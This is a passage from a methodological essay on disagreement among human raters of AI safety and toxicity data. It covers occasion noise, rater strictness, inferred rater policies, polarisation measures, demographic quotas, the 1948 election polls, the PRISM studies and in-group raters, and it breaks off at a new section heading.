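Separating occasion noise from lasting reactions to particular items requires the same person to rate the same item twice. With the invented variances from earlier (0.4 for strictness and 0.6 for the residual), two people's ratings of the same item have an average squared difference of 2.0, which is twice the sum of the variances. Suppose that one person's ratings of the same item on two days have an average squared difference of 0.8. Half of that, 0.4, is the variance of the occasion noise, so the remaining 0.2 of the residual is the variance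 of lasting reactions to particular items.

### Raters who look strict

A rater can stay stricter than others across rounds of labelling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six raters labelled material from TikTok. One chose the anti-immigrant label for 34 to 37 per cent of items, and the others chose it for 16 to 29 per cent. The difference appeared in a pilot, where all six judged the same 200 items, and again in the main phase, so neither a more anti-immigrant set of items nor one unusual day of labelling can explain it.

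It is harder to tell whether such a rater has high standards or a different understanding of the task. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater joined two experienced ones in the third round and marked 66.7 per cent of the items as stigmatising, while the other two marked 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. The newcomer may have been stricter, or may have missed a shared interpretation that the others had developed in earlier rounds, and the labels would look the same in either case.

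Expertise doesn't necessarily remove these differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on mental-health safety tests of AI in which three experts gave ratings. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20. A clearly negative value means the experts disagreed more than chance would produce, as can happen when one regularly scores low and another high. Their disagreement was probably systematic, though three people can't show how common this is among experts.

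### The same rater, two weeks later

Few researchers ask raters to label the same item twice. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. More than half were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. In most cases, raters labelled the item again in the same session, when they may have remembered their first answer. Two earlier studies varied the interval between labels and found that raters were less consistent when it was longer.

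Abercrombie and colleagues therefore had sixteen Americans label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Two tasks were social, asking whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two were linguistic, asking whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether a word such as "it" refers to something (anaphora). The last column of the table divides the share of labels that one rater changed by the share on which two raters differed. By the same reasoning as above, this gives the proportion of disagreement about an item that comes from occasion noise.

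| Task | Two raters differ | One rater changes | Occasion noise as a share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Entailment | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 77% |

Even the most consistent rater changed 18.5 per cent of their labels, and the least consistent changed 32.5 per cent, so the rate of change wasn't due to a few careless people. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports almost the same rate from an earlier experiment on hate speech, in which raters changed 25.5 per cent of their labels over a similar interval.

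The 81 per cent for offensive language is probably too high for ordinary data. It leaves only 19 per cent for all lasting differences between raters, whereas strictness alone accounts for 27 or 28 per cent of the disagreement about an item in DIVE and D3CODE. Abercrombie and colleagues picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed and used a yes-or-no label. A rater near the boundary can switch from "offensive" to "not offensive" after a very small change of mind that would hardly show on a five-point scale. The sample is also small, with 800 repeated labels per task, so the 25.6 per cent has a margin of error of at least three percentage points either way.

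Preferences between chatbot replies are unstable too, over as little as a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0 per cent of them. They chose the same reply in 17 of the 29 cases where they had originally found it only slightly better, and in 34 of the other 46. The project then tested its models only on pairs with a clear preference. This removes much of the occasion noise, but also the closest choices, on which people may disagree most.

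Raters also change judgements that have no moral content. When raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored the similarity of two replies a second time, they gave exactly the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases. A changed toxicity label therefore doesn't necessarily mean the rater was morally torn.

### A ceiling on what anyone can explain

Occasion noise limits how much of the disagreement any description of the raters can explain. Even a model given every lasting fact about a rater, including demographics, values, strictness and the usual reaction to each item, couldn't predict which answers the rater would change when asked again.

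We can roughly estimate how accurate this ideal model would be for the offensive-language labels. If raters gave their usual answer with the same probability p on every item, two answers would match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to the observed consistency of 0.744 gives a p of about 0.85, so the model would be right about 85 per cent of the time. If raters were instead certain about half the items and completely undecided about the rest, it would be right only about 74 per cent of the time. Models that predict individual labels should therefore be compared with a ceiling between 74 and 85 per cent, not 100 per cent.

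The ceiling also affects how we read the share of disagreement that demographics explain. In DIVE, demographics explain about 2.4 per cent of the disagreement about an image. If half of that disagreement were occasion noise, they would explain about 5 per cent of the part that anyone could explain. Most of that part would still come from lasting differences between individuals. Demographics also explain 8.9 per cent of the rater variance in DIVE. That figure would hardly change, because the model estimates each person's strictness from many ratings and so largely separates it from noise.

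Some raters may change a label because their opinion has changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that raters' beliefs evolve, so a different label after a long enough interval can be as sincere as the first. Two ratings aren't enough to tell a changed opinion from noise, but a longer series can be, because noisy labels switch back and forth while a new opinion tends to last. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) collected such series for choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating some scenarios in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

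Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeats would also reveal why people disagree about an item. When raters disagree with each other, the item should be subjective if each rater is consistent, and ambiguous or difficult if they are not. Two researchers independently classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications had no significant relationship with the raters' consistency or agreement. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, scoring 0.26 for offensive language after correction for chance.

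This doesn't rule out the idea, because the experiment measured each item's stability with only 16 repeats. Even if all the offensive-language items were equally stable, chance alone would give their measured stability a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 15 points, so roughly half the variance between items was due to chance.

### When raters read the instructions differently

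Repeated ratings can't reveal a misread instruction, because a rater who misreads it today will probably misread it again in two weeks. Training can help. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), raters who knew the politics of Myanmar but weren't necessarily experts on hate speech discussed their labels after each round, and agreement within pairs rose from 68.75 per cent to 93 per cent by the fourth round.

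Some of them had presumably understood the definition differently at first. But discussion can also persuade someone to give up a sincere opinion, and the final labels don't show which happened. The 93 per cent is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. A corrected score can be much lower when hate speech is rare. In the paper's example, one rater correctly labels a single post out of 100 as hateful and the other labels none, so they agree on 99 posts but their chance-corrected agreement is 0.

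Raters can agree more in a second round even if their understanding has not improved. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored some texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.68, whereas correlations between raters in the first round had been below 0.25. Each rater's new scores also matched the other's new scores better than their own old ones. Both may have settled on a similar reading of the task, but many of the texts were rescored because their first scores had been far apart. This selection favoured texts with unusually large errors in the first round, so some convergence would have followed even if neither rater had learned anything.

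### Inferring a rater's policy from the labels

Asking raters for their reasons takes time, and people can't always report them accurately. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead infer each rater's implicit safety policy, the rules by which that person seems to decide what is unsafe. They do this from the labels alone:

1. A language model lists concepts that are relevant to safety in a collection of texts, and a program merges similar ones. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, become "ammunition".
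2. A program marks which concepts appear in each text. The concepts describe content and behaviour, such as "the model asks a follow-up question", without judging whether they are harmful.
3. For each rater, an algorithm finds a short set of rules that reproduces the rater's labels. A text is unsafe if it matches any rule, and each rule is a combination of concepts. Without a match, the text is safe.
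4. The researchers compare the rules of different raters, or of a rater and the safety experts.

A second version replaces the rules with a logistic regression in which concepts can only make a text less safe.

To validate the method, Oesterling and colleagues used five language models to rate two existing collections of prompts and replies, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. The regression reproduced 73 to 82 per cent of the models' labels on BeaverTails and 74 to 79 per cent on WildGuardMix. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy above 80 per cent, but only three of the five models exceeded that, and only on BeaverTails. The rules were about as accurate overall but missed 22 to 53 per cent of the replies the models had labelled unsafe.

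Another test used two versions of GPT-4o, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The method recovered this difference from their labels. Finally, a language model edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that had triggered a rule, and in most cases the simulated rater's new label matched the method's prediction. These results show that the method can find simple, consistently applied policies, but people who change a quarter of their labels within two weeks are much harder to describe.

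When Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to DICES-350, they found three ways in which raters' rules differed from the experts':

- Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was safe. They seem to have judged the whole conversation and not just the final reply.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
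- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which might encourage the user to continue.

Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as gaps in the policy. The distinction is useful to developers, who can clarify an instruction much more easily than they can change someone's values. A rule on whether a change of subject counts as a safe reply might remove some disagreement that would otherwise look like personal conviction.

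The classification is uncertain, though. A rater who understood the task might believe that a friendly reply to a racist user is harmful, and would give the same labels as someone who judged the whole conversation. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. They also used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded for poor work, so some apparent policies may just reflect raters rushing.

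The paper illustrates each pattern with one conversation, which doesn't show how much disagreement the pattern causes. All three patterns make raters harsher than the experts, so they can't explain the much more common case in which the experts chose "unsafe" and most raters chose "safe".

Oesterling and colleagues also compared the rules of demographic groups. A rule about false claims combined with a kind reply that changes the subject matched the majority label among millennials but not among older raters. The rule covers, for example, a conversation in which a user argues that the Earth is flat and the chatbot ends up asking about Mount Everest. To check that such rules are meaningful, they counted how often a group's unique rules matched conversations that the group called unsafe and another group called safe.

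That check is weak if the rules come from the same 350 conversations. An algorithm that fits rules to each group's labels will find some that match the differences between groups, even if raters are grouped at random. Repeating the analysis with demographic profiles shuffled among the raters would show how many unique rules chance produces.

### Group disagreement as signal, the rest as noise

A developer who trains a model on individual ratings wants to keep sincere disagreement and discard mistakes. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to do this with a Bayesian model that accounts for each rater's apparent competence and whether disagreement follows group boundaries. On synthetic data with known correct answers, NUTMEG recovered those answers better than traditional ways of combining labels. Models trained on its output also outperformed those trained on traditionally combined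 labels and, according to a thesis version of the paper, those trained on every individual rating.

This is sensible if sincere disagreement is mostly between groups and individual deviations are mostly errors. But raters also have lasting differences within groups. Such a model may classify someone who consistently dissents from their own group as incompetent, even though repeating the task would show that their answers are stable. A test on synthetic data can't settle how often this happens, because the result depends on how much stable disagreement within groups the researchers build into the data. The gain over individual ratings suggests that removing noise helps in practice, but some of what was removed may not have been noise.

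### Polarisation that no grouping removes

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) ask whether any grouping of the available raters, by a recorded or unknown attribute, could explain the disagreement about an item.

They measure polarisation by whether the ratings have more than one peak. They take the largest rise in the histogram moving away from the highest peak, and divide it by the height of that peak. For example, if 40, 10, 10, 30 and 10 per cent of raters choose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively on a five-point scale, the largest rise is from 10 to 30 per cent, so the polarisation is 20/40, or 0.5. A histogram with a single peak scores 0.

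For each item, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos then look for the least polarised set of three or more raters. They call that set's score the item's "inherent" polarisation, meaning polarisation that no group could explain. Many items scored above zero in the Kumar and Sap datasets, which have about five or six ratings per item, but every item in DICES scored zero. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that the smaller panels may lack members of some hidden group that would explain the disagreement, and that the DICES items are less polarised.

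A simpler explanation is that the search is almost certain to succeed when there are enough raters. The study's DICES question, about unfair bias, has three possible answers, "Yes", "No" and "Unsure". Among any five raters, if nobody said "Unsure", at least three gave the same answer, which forms a single peak. If somebody did say "Unsure", at least two of the other four gave the same answer, and those two form a single peak with the unsure rater. The score must therefore be zero for every item with five or more raters, whatever their answers.

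Five raters using a five-point scale can avoid a score of zero. With ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, every set of three or more has a gap between its peaks, and the lowest possible polarisation is 0.5. But with 11 raters, at least three must have chosen the same point, which again guarantees a score of zero. The contrast between DICES and the Kumar data therefore reflects the number of raters and answer options more than it reflects hidden groups. Three people who happen to agree about one conversation may have nothing else in common and may not agree about the next.

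### What the attribution measure finds

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also propose a measure for recorded groups, called apunim. It compares the average polarisation within a group to what one would expect in random groups of the same size:

apunim = (polarisation within the group − expected polarisation) / (1 − expected polarisation)

They calculate polarisation separately for each item, because pooling items can hide opposite reactions. If women object to one comment and men to another, each gender's pooled ratings have two peaks, even though members of the same gender agree about each comment. An asterisk in the table marks a result they report as significant at the 5 per cent level.

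| Group | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | Sap | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters | −0.043* | 0.091* | – | 0.207* |
| Asian raters | 0.066* | 0.011 | – | 0.073 |
| Latino raters | −0.003 | −0.133* | – | 0.026 |
| White raters | −0.020 | −0.120* | 0.000 | −0.044 |
| Men | −0.019 | 0.028* | 0.091* | 0.042 |
| Women | 0.022 | −0.025* | −0.244* | −0.037 |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that ethnicity and gender are consistent causes of polarisation, but the table gives limited support for this. Ethnicity is significant in three of the four data sets, but the value for Black raters is negative in DICES-350 and positive in DICES-990. The difference between women and men is significant in only two data sets.

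The meaning of positive and negative values is also unclear. According to the formula, a positive value means that a group is more divided than a random group, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret a positive value as disagreement with the other raters and a negative one as division within the group. The formula's interpretation seems to fit the DICES-350 results better, since the category with a clearly positive value combines East and South Asian raters, who differed from White raters in opposite directions. Anyone using these values to describe a particular group would first need to check the sign in the software.

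The significance tests may also produce too many significant results. They form new random groups for each item, whereas a real group has the same members across conversations. If several members of a small group happen to be equally strict, the group will look united on hundreds of items, and the test will treat every item as independent evidence. GRASP avoided this problem by moving each rater's demographic profile together with all of that rater's labels.

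Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that a reasonably reliable estimate needs at most about 20 raters per item. They repeatedly drew panels of different sizes and found that the estimates became only slightly more stable beyond 20. They acknowledge that the evidence for panels this large comes almost entirely from DICES. The gain from each additional rater always shrinks as a panel grows, so the choice of 20 depends on how much error a developer will accept. If half of all potential raters would object to an item, the share who object in a random panel of 20 will typically fall between 28 and 72 per cent. A group that makes up a tenth of the panel would have two members, fewer than the three that the measure requires.

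## What demographic quotas change in a rater panel

Demographic quotas add little precision to an estimate of what the whole population thinks about an item, but they can keep that estimate from leaning towards one group. They can also give useful separate estimates for each group, but only with far more raters than most projects recruit.

### A slightly more precise average

The ideal version of a quota is stratified sampling, which means choosing people at random within each group. If every group's share of the panel matches its share of the population, the panel can't contain too many women or too few older people by bad luck. Chance still decides which women and which older people take part. The variance of the panel's average is then

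variance = (1 − R²) × σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of all potential ratings of the item, n is the number of raters and R² is the share of the variance that lies between groups. A panel chosen entirely at random has a variance of σ²/n.

If demographics explain 5 per cent of the variance in ratings (an R² of 5 per cent), stratifying the panel by demographics reduces the variance of its average rating by 5 per cent. Adding five raters to a panel of 100 chosen completely at random would have about the same effect (1/0.95 is about 1.05).

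This estimate overstates the benefit of quotas when the panel judges a single item, because the average of about 5 per cent that Saakyan and colleagues found is a share of the rater variance only. In DIVE, demographics explain 2.4 per cent of the disagreement about an image, so 100 stratified raters would be worth about 102 random ones. The gain approaches the earlier estimate only if each rater judges many items and the developer averages over all of them.

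Filling the last places in a quota can take a lot of time and money. If precision is the only aim and balancing the panel adds more than about 5 per cent to the cost, the developer would do better to recruit more raters instead.

### A pool with the wrong mix

Quotas help more when the rater pool differs from the population in a way that recruiting more raters won't fix. In the earlier example, 45 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B would call an item unsafe, and each group makes up half of the population, so the population figure is 52.5 per cent. If 80 per cent of the rater pool comes from group A, the expected figure is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60, or 48 per cent, and the majority changes from "unsafe" to "safe".

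With two groups, the size of this error is the gap between the groups multiplied by the imbalance. Here it is 15 points × (0.8 − 0.5), or 4.5 points. The number of raters isn't in the formula, so a larger panel from the same pool leans just as far. The chance error does shrink:

| Raters | Typical chance error | Error from the skewed pool | Majority says "unsafe", skewed pool | Majority says "unsafe", balanced pool |
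|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 4.5 points | 46% | 55% |
| 25 | 10 points | 4.5 points | 42% | 60% |
| 123 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 33% | 71% |
| 1,001 | 1.6 points | 4.5 points | 10% | 94% |

With five raters, the chance error is about five times the error from the skewed pool, and a panel from either pool is not much better than a coin toss. The two errors are equal at about 123 raters. With 1,001 raters, a panel from the balanced pool nearly always reaches the population's answer, while one from the skewed pool nearly always reaches the opposite answer.

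A project with five raters per item can ignore the demographic mix for a single item but not for a whole data set, because chance errors on different items partly cancel and the bias from a skewed pool doesn't. Suppose that 100 people from the skewed pool each rate 50 items, which gives 1,000 items five ratings each, and that the gap between the groups is the same on every item. If differences in raters' strictness account for a quarter of the disagreement, the chance error in the overall rate of "unsafe" is about 2.6 percentage points, smaller than the 4.5-point bias from the skewed pool. A filter trained on these labels would be too lenient.

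The formula also shows when leaving out a group hardly affects the overall figure. In the Kumar data, LGBTQ+ raters had about a 41 per cent chance of calling a comment toxic when other raters had a 30 per cent chance. If 16 per cent of the population were LGBTQ+, as in that sample, a pool without LGBTQ+ raters would underestimate the population's chance of calling such a comment toxic by only about 1.8 percentage points. Few labels would change, so a developer who cares only about the population average has little reason to set a quota for a small group.

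### Separate answers for each group

A developer may instead want to know what each group thinks. To compare groups A and B on a single item, the number of raters needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

where p_A and p_B are the shares who would call the item unsafe. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which means that four out of five such studies would detect the gap. For 45 and 60 per cent, the answer is about 170 raters per group. A gap half as large would require roughly four times as many.

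DICES-350 had unusually many ratings per conversation, but few from each combination of age and ethnicity. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for ten raters per combination but kept fewer than eight on average. With eight raters in each, a comparison of two combinations could reliably detect only differences of at least 60 points on a single conversation.

Pooling many items helps test whether one group is stricter in general, but a rater's own strictness doesn't average out over items. The next table uses the invented variances from earlier, with a gap of 0.28 points between two groups, a rater variance of 0.38 within each group and a residual variance of 0.6.

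| Items per rater | Raters needed per group | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 392 |
| 10 | 88 | 1,760 |
| 50 | 78 | 7,800 |
| 500 | 76 | 76,000 |

Pooling ten items instead of one cuts the number of raters needed by more than half. Going from 50 items to 500 cuts it by only two per group and requires almost ten times as many ratings. Pooling also doesn't help a developer who wants to know how a group reacts to one particular reply.

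Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities make 30 combinations, as in DIVE, and adding four cultural quadrants makes 120. With 170 raters per combination, a panel would need 5,100 people for 30 combinations and 20,400 for 120. Even with 24 per combination, roughly DIVE's number, 120 combinations would need about 2,900 people. Saakyan and colleagues recommend stratifying by all four attributes, but none of the eight data sets they examined was stratified this way.

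A simpler option is to set quotas for each attribute separately, which requires 14 quotas instead of 120. This is enough to correct the overall average if the effects of the attributes simply add together, but the panel can still have no raters with some combinations of attributes.

Quotas that improve the estimate for a small group can make the overall estimate worse. Suppose one group is a tenth of the population and a developer recruits 300 raters. A proportional quota gives 30 raters from that group and a typical error of about 9 points in its estimate. Equal quotas give 150 raters from each group and reduce the small group's typical error to about 4 points. But the plain average of the whole panel then gives the small group five times its proper weight, which shifts the average by 6 points if the groups differ by 15. Weighting each group back to its population share removes that shift,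 but makes the 300 raters only about as informative as 183 chosen at random.

### The quotas that missed Truman

All these calculations assume that the raters within each group are a random sample of it. A quota doesn't ensure this, as American pollsters discovered in the presidential election of 1948. *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* compares the forecasts of the three main polling organisations with the result, in per cent:

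| Candidate | Crossley | Gallup | Roper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman (Democrat) | 45 | 44 | 38 | 50 |
| Dewey (Republican) | 50 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| Others | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

All three polls used quotas. Each interviewer had to find set numbers of people by sex, age, race, economic status and area, but could otherwise choose whom to interview. Republicans were apparently slightly easier to find and interview, so the samples could match the population on every listed attribute and still contain too many Dewey voters.

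Quotas weren't the only reason the polls failed in 1948. Frankovic, in *It's All About The Sample*, says the pollsters stopped interviewing two weeks before the election because they believed campaigns changed few minds. According to Time magazine, George Gallup blamed undecided voters and supporters of a third candidate, Henry Wallace, who had moved to Truman. A Social Science Research Council review panel nevertheless recommended that pollsters replace quotas with probability sampling, in which every member of the population has a measurable chance of selection. Frankovic also describes a similar failure in Britain in 1992, when many polls used quotas and wrongly predicted a Labour victory.

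Quota polls did well in American elections before 1948. They can work for years if the people who are easy to recruit happen to think like the rest of their group, but nobody can tell from the quotas alone when this stops being true.

Raters on a crowdwork platform select themselves by joining the platform and accepting the task, rather than being chosen by an interviewer. A retired person who does this may differ from most retired people. Suppose that the available raters in groups A and B are each 5 points more lenient than the groups they come from. A perfectly balanced panel would then give 47.5 per cent instead of 52.5. This error would be as large as the one from the skewed pool, yet the table of recruited raters would match the quotas exactly. The pollsters learned of their mistake when officials counted the votes, but there is no equivalent count for whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe,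 so a similar error in a rater panel could go unnoticed indefinitely.

### Matching PRISM to the census

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe how such recruitment works in practice. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific to hold conversations with chatbots and rate the replies. For Britain and the United States, they used Prolific's "representative sample" service, which matches a sample to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The service requires at least 300 people per country.

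The service sets a quota for each attribute separately, not for combinations of attributes. If a place takes too long to fill, as can happen with people over 65, the service gives it to someone from another group. Some participants lost their places when cyberattacks interrupted the study, then returned after others had replaced them. The researchers kept both the returning participants and their replacements, and ended with 386 people in the American study and 341 in the British one.

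The American sample had too many White and middle-aged people, so Kirk and colleagues tried to correct both samples afterwards. They used census data to calculate how many people each combination of age, gender and ethnicity should have, and drew that many where they could. Some targets couldn't be met exactly, such as 0.83 young Black women, and some combinations had no members to draw. This reduced the American sample from 297 eligible people to 230 and the British sample from 283 to 243. The shares were then within about 7 percentage points of the census, but the British sample still had too few people over 65 and the American sample too many White participants.

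Cutting the sample from 297 to 230 people to match the census raises the variance of an average by about 29 per cent, several times the reduction that stratification could achieve. The correction is therefore worthwhile only if the bias it removes outweighs this increase. If two groups differ by 15 points, an imbalance of 7 percentage points in their shares of the sample produces an error of about 1 point, while the chance error with 230 people is about 3 points. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller sample represents people less well on everything the census match leaves out, such as income, education and politics. The correction also removed non-binary participants, because the census figures had no category for them.

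In the rest of the world, the platform's membership limited what quotas could achieve. The researchers gave each region a similar number of places and balanced countries by gender where possible. But all 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, so filling the African places gave no data on people living in Nigeria or Kenya.

Kirk and colleagues also used the British and American samples to simulate how recruitment affects which chatbot is chosen. They repeatedly drew a panel, picked the chatbot it rated highest on average, and calculated how satisfied various groups would be with that choice. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and others were 100 people who were all men, all White or all at least 45 years old. Smaller random panels were more likely to choose a chatbot that the population liked less. In the American sample, the choices of all-male panels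 also left the population less satisfied than those of random panels of 100.

More surprisingly, the all-White panels did better than mixed panels for the American sample as a whole, but worse for its non-White members. This may be partly because White participants dominate the sample's average, so a panel that reflects only their tastes can score well on it. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see no reason to recruit non-White raters. No chatbot came close to suiting everyone, and even the most popular one was a participant's first choice less than half the time it appeared.

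### Does the panel change the trained model?

A difference between raters matters to users only if it carries over into the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such differences do. The study recruited 1,095 Americans and Germans through Prolific. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Many of the replies were offensive because an uncensored model had written them.

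Ali and colleagues gave each participant a separate baseline in their regression, which avoids overstating statistical significance as some earlier studies did. Men rated the replies as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27 per cent higher than liberals did. The model is ordinal, so these percentages are presumably differences in odds, not in points on the rating scale.

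The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. The table also includes two comparisons unrelated to who the raters were.

| Training data compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal raters, with conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
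| White raters, with Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women, with men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point ratings, with yes-or-no ratings | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All individual ratings, with majority votes | Toxicity | −0.084 |

The three group differences were statistically significant and ranged from 3.5 to 5 percentage points. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote changed toxicity by more than twice as much as replacing men's ratings with women's. Keeping every rating also produced a larger dataset, with 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 replies, but size can't be the whole explanation, because averaging, which gives one value per reply, worked almost as well.

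A quota would usually change the model by less than the differences shown in the table, because the experiment compared panels made up entirely of one group. If the effect is proportional to the panel's composition, moving from 80 per cent women to 50 per cent would change the toxicity score by about 0.01.

Even the differences in the table may partly reflect the particular people recruited. All seven models were trained on ratings from the same people, so their agreement doesn't show that another sample of Black and White raters would give the same result. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five replies. Retraining the models on random groups of that size would show how large a difference chance produces.

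A model trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness when judged by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. Black users might still prefer that model, but the researchers would have to ask Black raters to judge the trained models to find out.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and another was also adapted to the individual participant. Participants preferred these two models to the others, which were a standard model with no extra training on PRISM ratings and one given a description of the participant in its instructions. However, the individually adapted model was only marginally better than the pooled one.

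This suggests that people in a diverse pool share many preferences that fine-tuning can pick up, including some that may not be good for them, such as for longer and more flattering replies. It doesn't show that the pool's diversity mattered, because none of the four models was trained with only British or only young raters.

### A say for affected groups

One argument for quotas is that a group's place on a panel shouldn't depend on how much of the variance it explains. Labels influence which insults a filter removes and which requests a chatbot refuses. On this view, people who have to live with those decisions have a claim to take part in them, even if their answers turn out to resemble everyone else's. Similarly, left-handed people are entitled to vote even if handedness explains none of the variance in voting.

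Kirk and colleagues make a version of this argument for PRISM, which they describe as motivated by participation as a form of justice. They add the practical reason that local people have specialised knowledge of what their communities need. The simulated panels also support the argument, since non-White participants were worse off when only White participants chose, although the average did not show this.

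Quotas may still give a small group only token representation. If the group disagrees with the rest of the panel, it loses a majority vote whether it fills a tenth of the places or a fifth, so its members give their opinion without affecting the outcome. Kirk and colleagues make a related criticism of their own project. They call the participation "thin" because the people whose feedback improves a chatbot don't usually share in the profits, and they argue that effective participation requires being heard as well as asked.

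This is a good objection to quotas followed by a majority vote, but it doesn't defeat the groups' claim to a say. It implies that the developer must also change how it uses the ratings, for example by reporting each group's answers separately and explaining any decision to override them.

Separate reporting also risks making one member a spokesperson for the group. Suppose that 60 per cent of a group would call an item unsafe. A single member would give the minority answer 40 per cent of the time. The majority of three members would differ from the group's majority 35 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25 members about 15 per cent of the time. Nobody should therefore read one person's answer as the view of, say, older Latina women, even if a panel with one person per combination of age, gender and ethnicity may look inclusive. Saakyan and colleagues warn that data on cultural differences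 could likewise encourage people to stereotype individuals by background.

Raters may prefer to speak for themselves rather than for a demographic group. In a survey for *PRISM-X*, participants were more favourable towards personalising a chatbot from judgements they had explicitly given than from their demographics. The question was about chatbots, so the result is only indirect evidence about panels.

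Quotas also raise a privacy objection, because organisers have to ask for each attribute, and disclosing someone's ethnicity, religion or sexuality to the wrong people can endanger them. Each added attribute also makes a rater easier to identify. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes and prohibited users of PRISM from trying to identify participants, but they acknowledge that risks remain because many conversations were about sensitive subjects. Some countries had so few active workers that balancing the sample by gender would have compromised their privacy. Publishing broader categories reduces the risk but can hide the differences that the quotas were meant to reveal, as happened when DICES-350 combined East and South Asian raters.

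## Other ways to choose and weight raters

A uniform quota assigns the same mix of raters to every item. But a group can be about as strict as everyone else on average and still react differently to particular items, so the mix may matter a lot for some items and hardly at all for others. Developers can instead match raters to items, collect answers first and then decide whose to count, or weight the answers to correct the balance of raters.

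### Raters from the group an item targets

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) matched raters to posts on a large scale. It took 2,520 machine-written statements about minorities and had a language model write conversations around them, producing 6,822 posts in total. Each post targets one of eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim or LGBTQ+ people, or women. The 828 raters, all living in the United States, gave about 40,000 ratings. Three members of the targeted group (in-group raters) and three people outside it (out-group raters) rated each post.

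In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts, but panels of three would often disagree even if the groups had identical views. If a quarter of each group would call a post toxic, the two panels' majorities would differ 26 per cent of the time. A comparison with randomly formed panels, like the one for CREHate, would show how much of the disagreement depends on group membership.

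The direction of the disagreement is more informative, because chance alone should have produced errors in both directions about equally often. Out-group raters called posts toxic more often than in-group raters did, especially posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, but they judged posts about Asian people less harshly than in-group raters did.

The same pattern appeared for posts about Black people, although Black raters in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus were stricter about such comments. The wording of the question may explain the difference. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group, so out-group raters had to guess how other people would feel and may have been cautious. Recruiting in-group raters therefore won't necessarily make the labels stricter.

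Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model on different labels and tested it against in-group labels on 669 new posts:

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Training on in-group labels gained 2.9 percentage points, or about 19 posts, over training on out-group labels. The gain over the combined labels was only about two posts, which could easily be chance. A panel that is half in-group may therefore be enough to train a filter, even one meant to follow in-group judgements.

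Matching addresses the part of the rater-by-item variance that comes from whether raters belong to the targeted group. Its main drawback is that someone has to identify the target before assigning raters. The machine-written statements came with that information, but ordinary comments don't.

### Predicting what the targeted group would say

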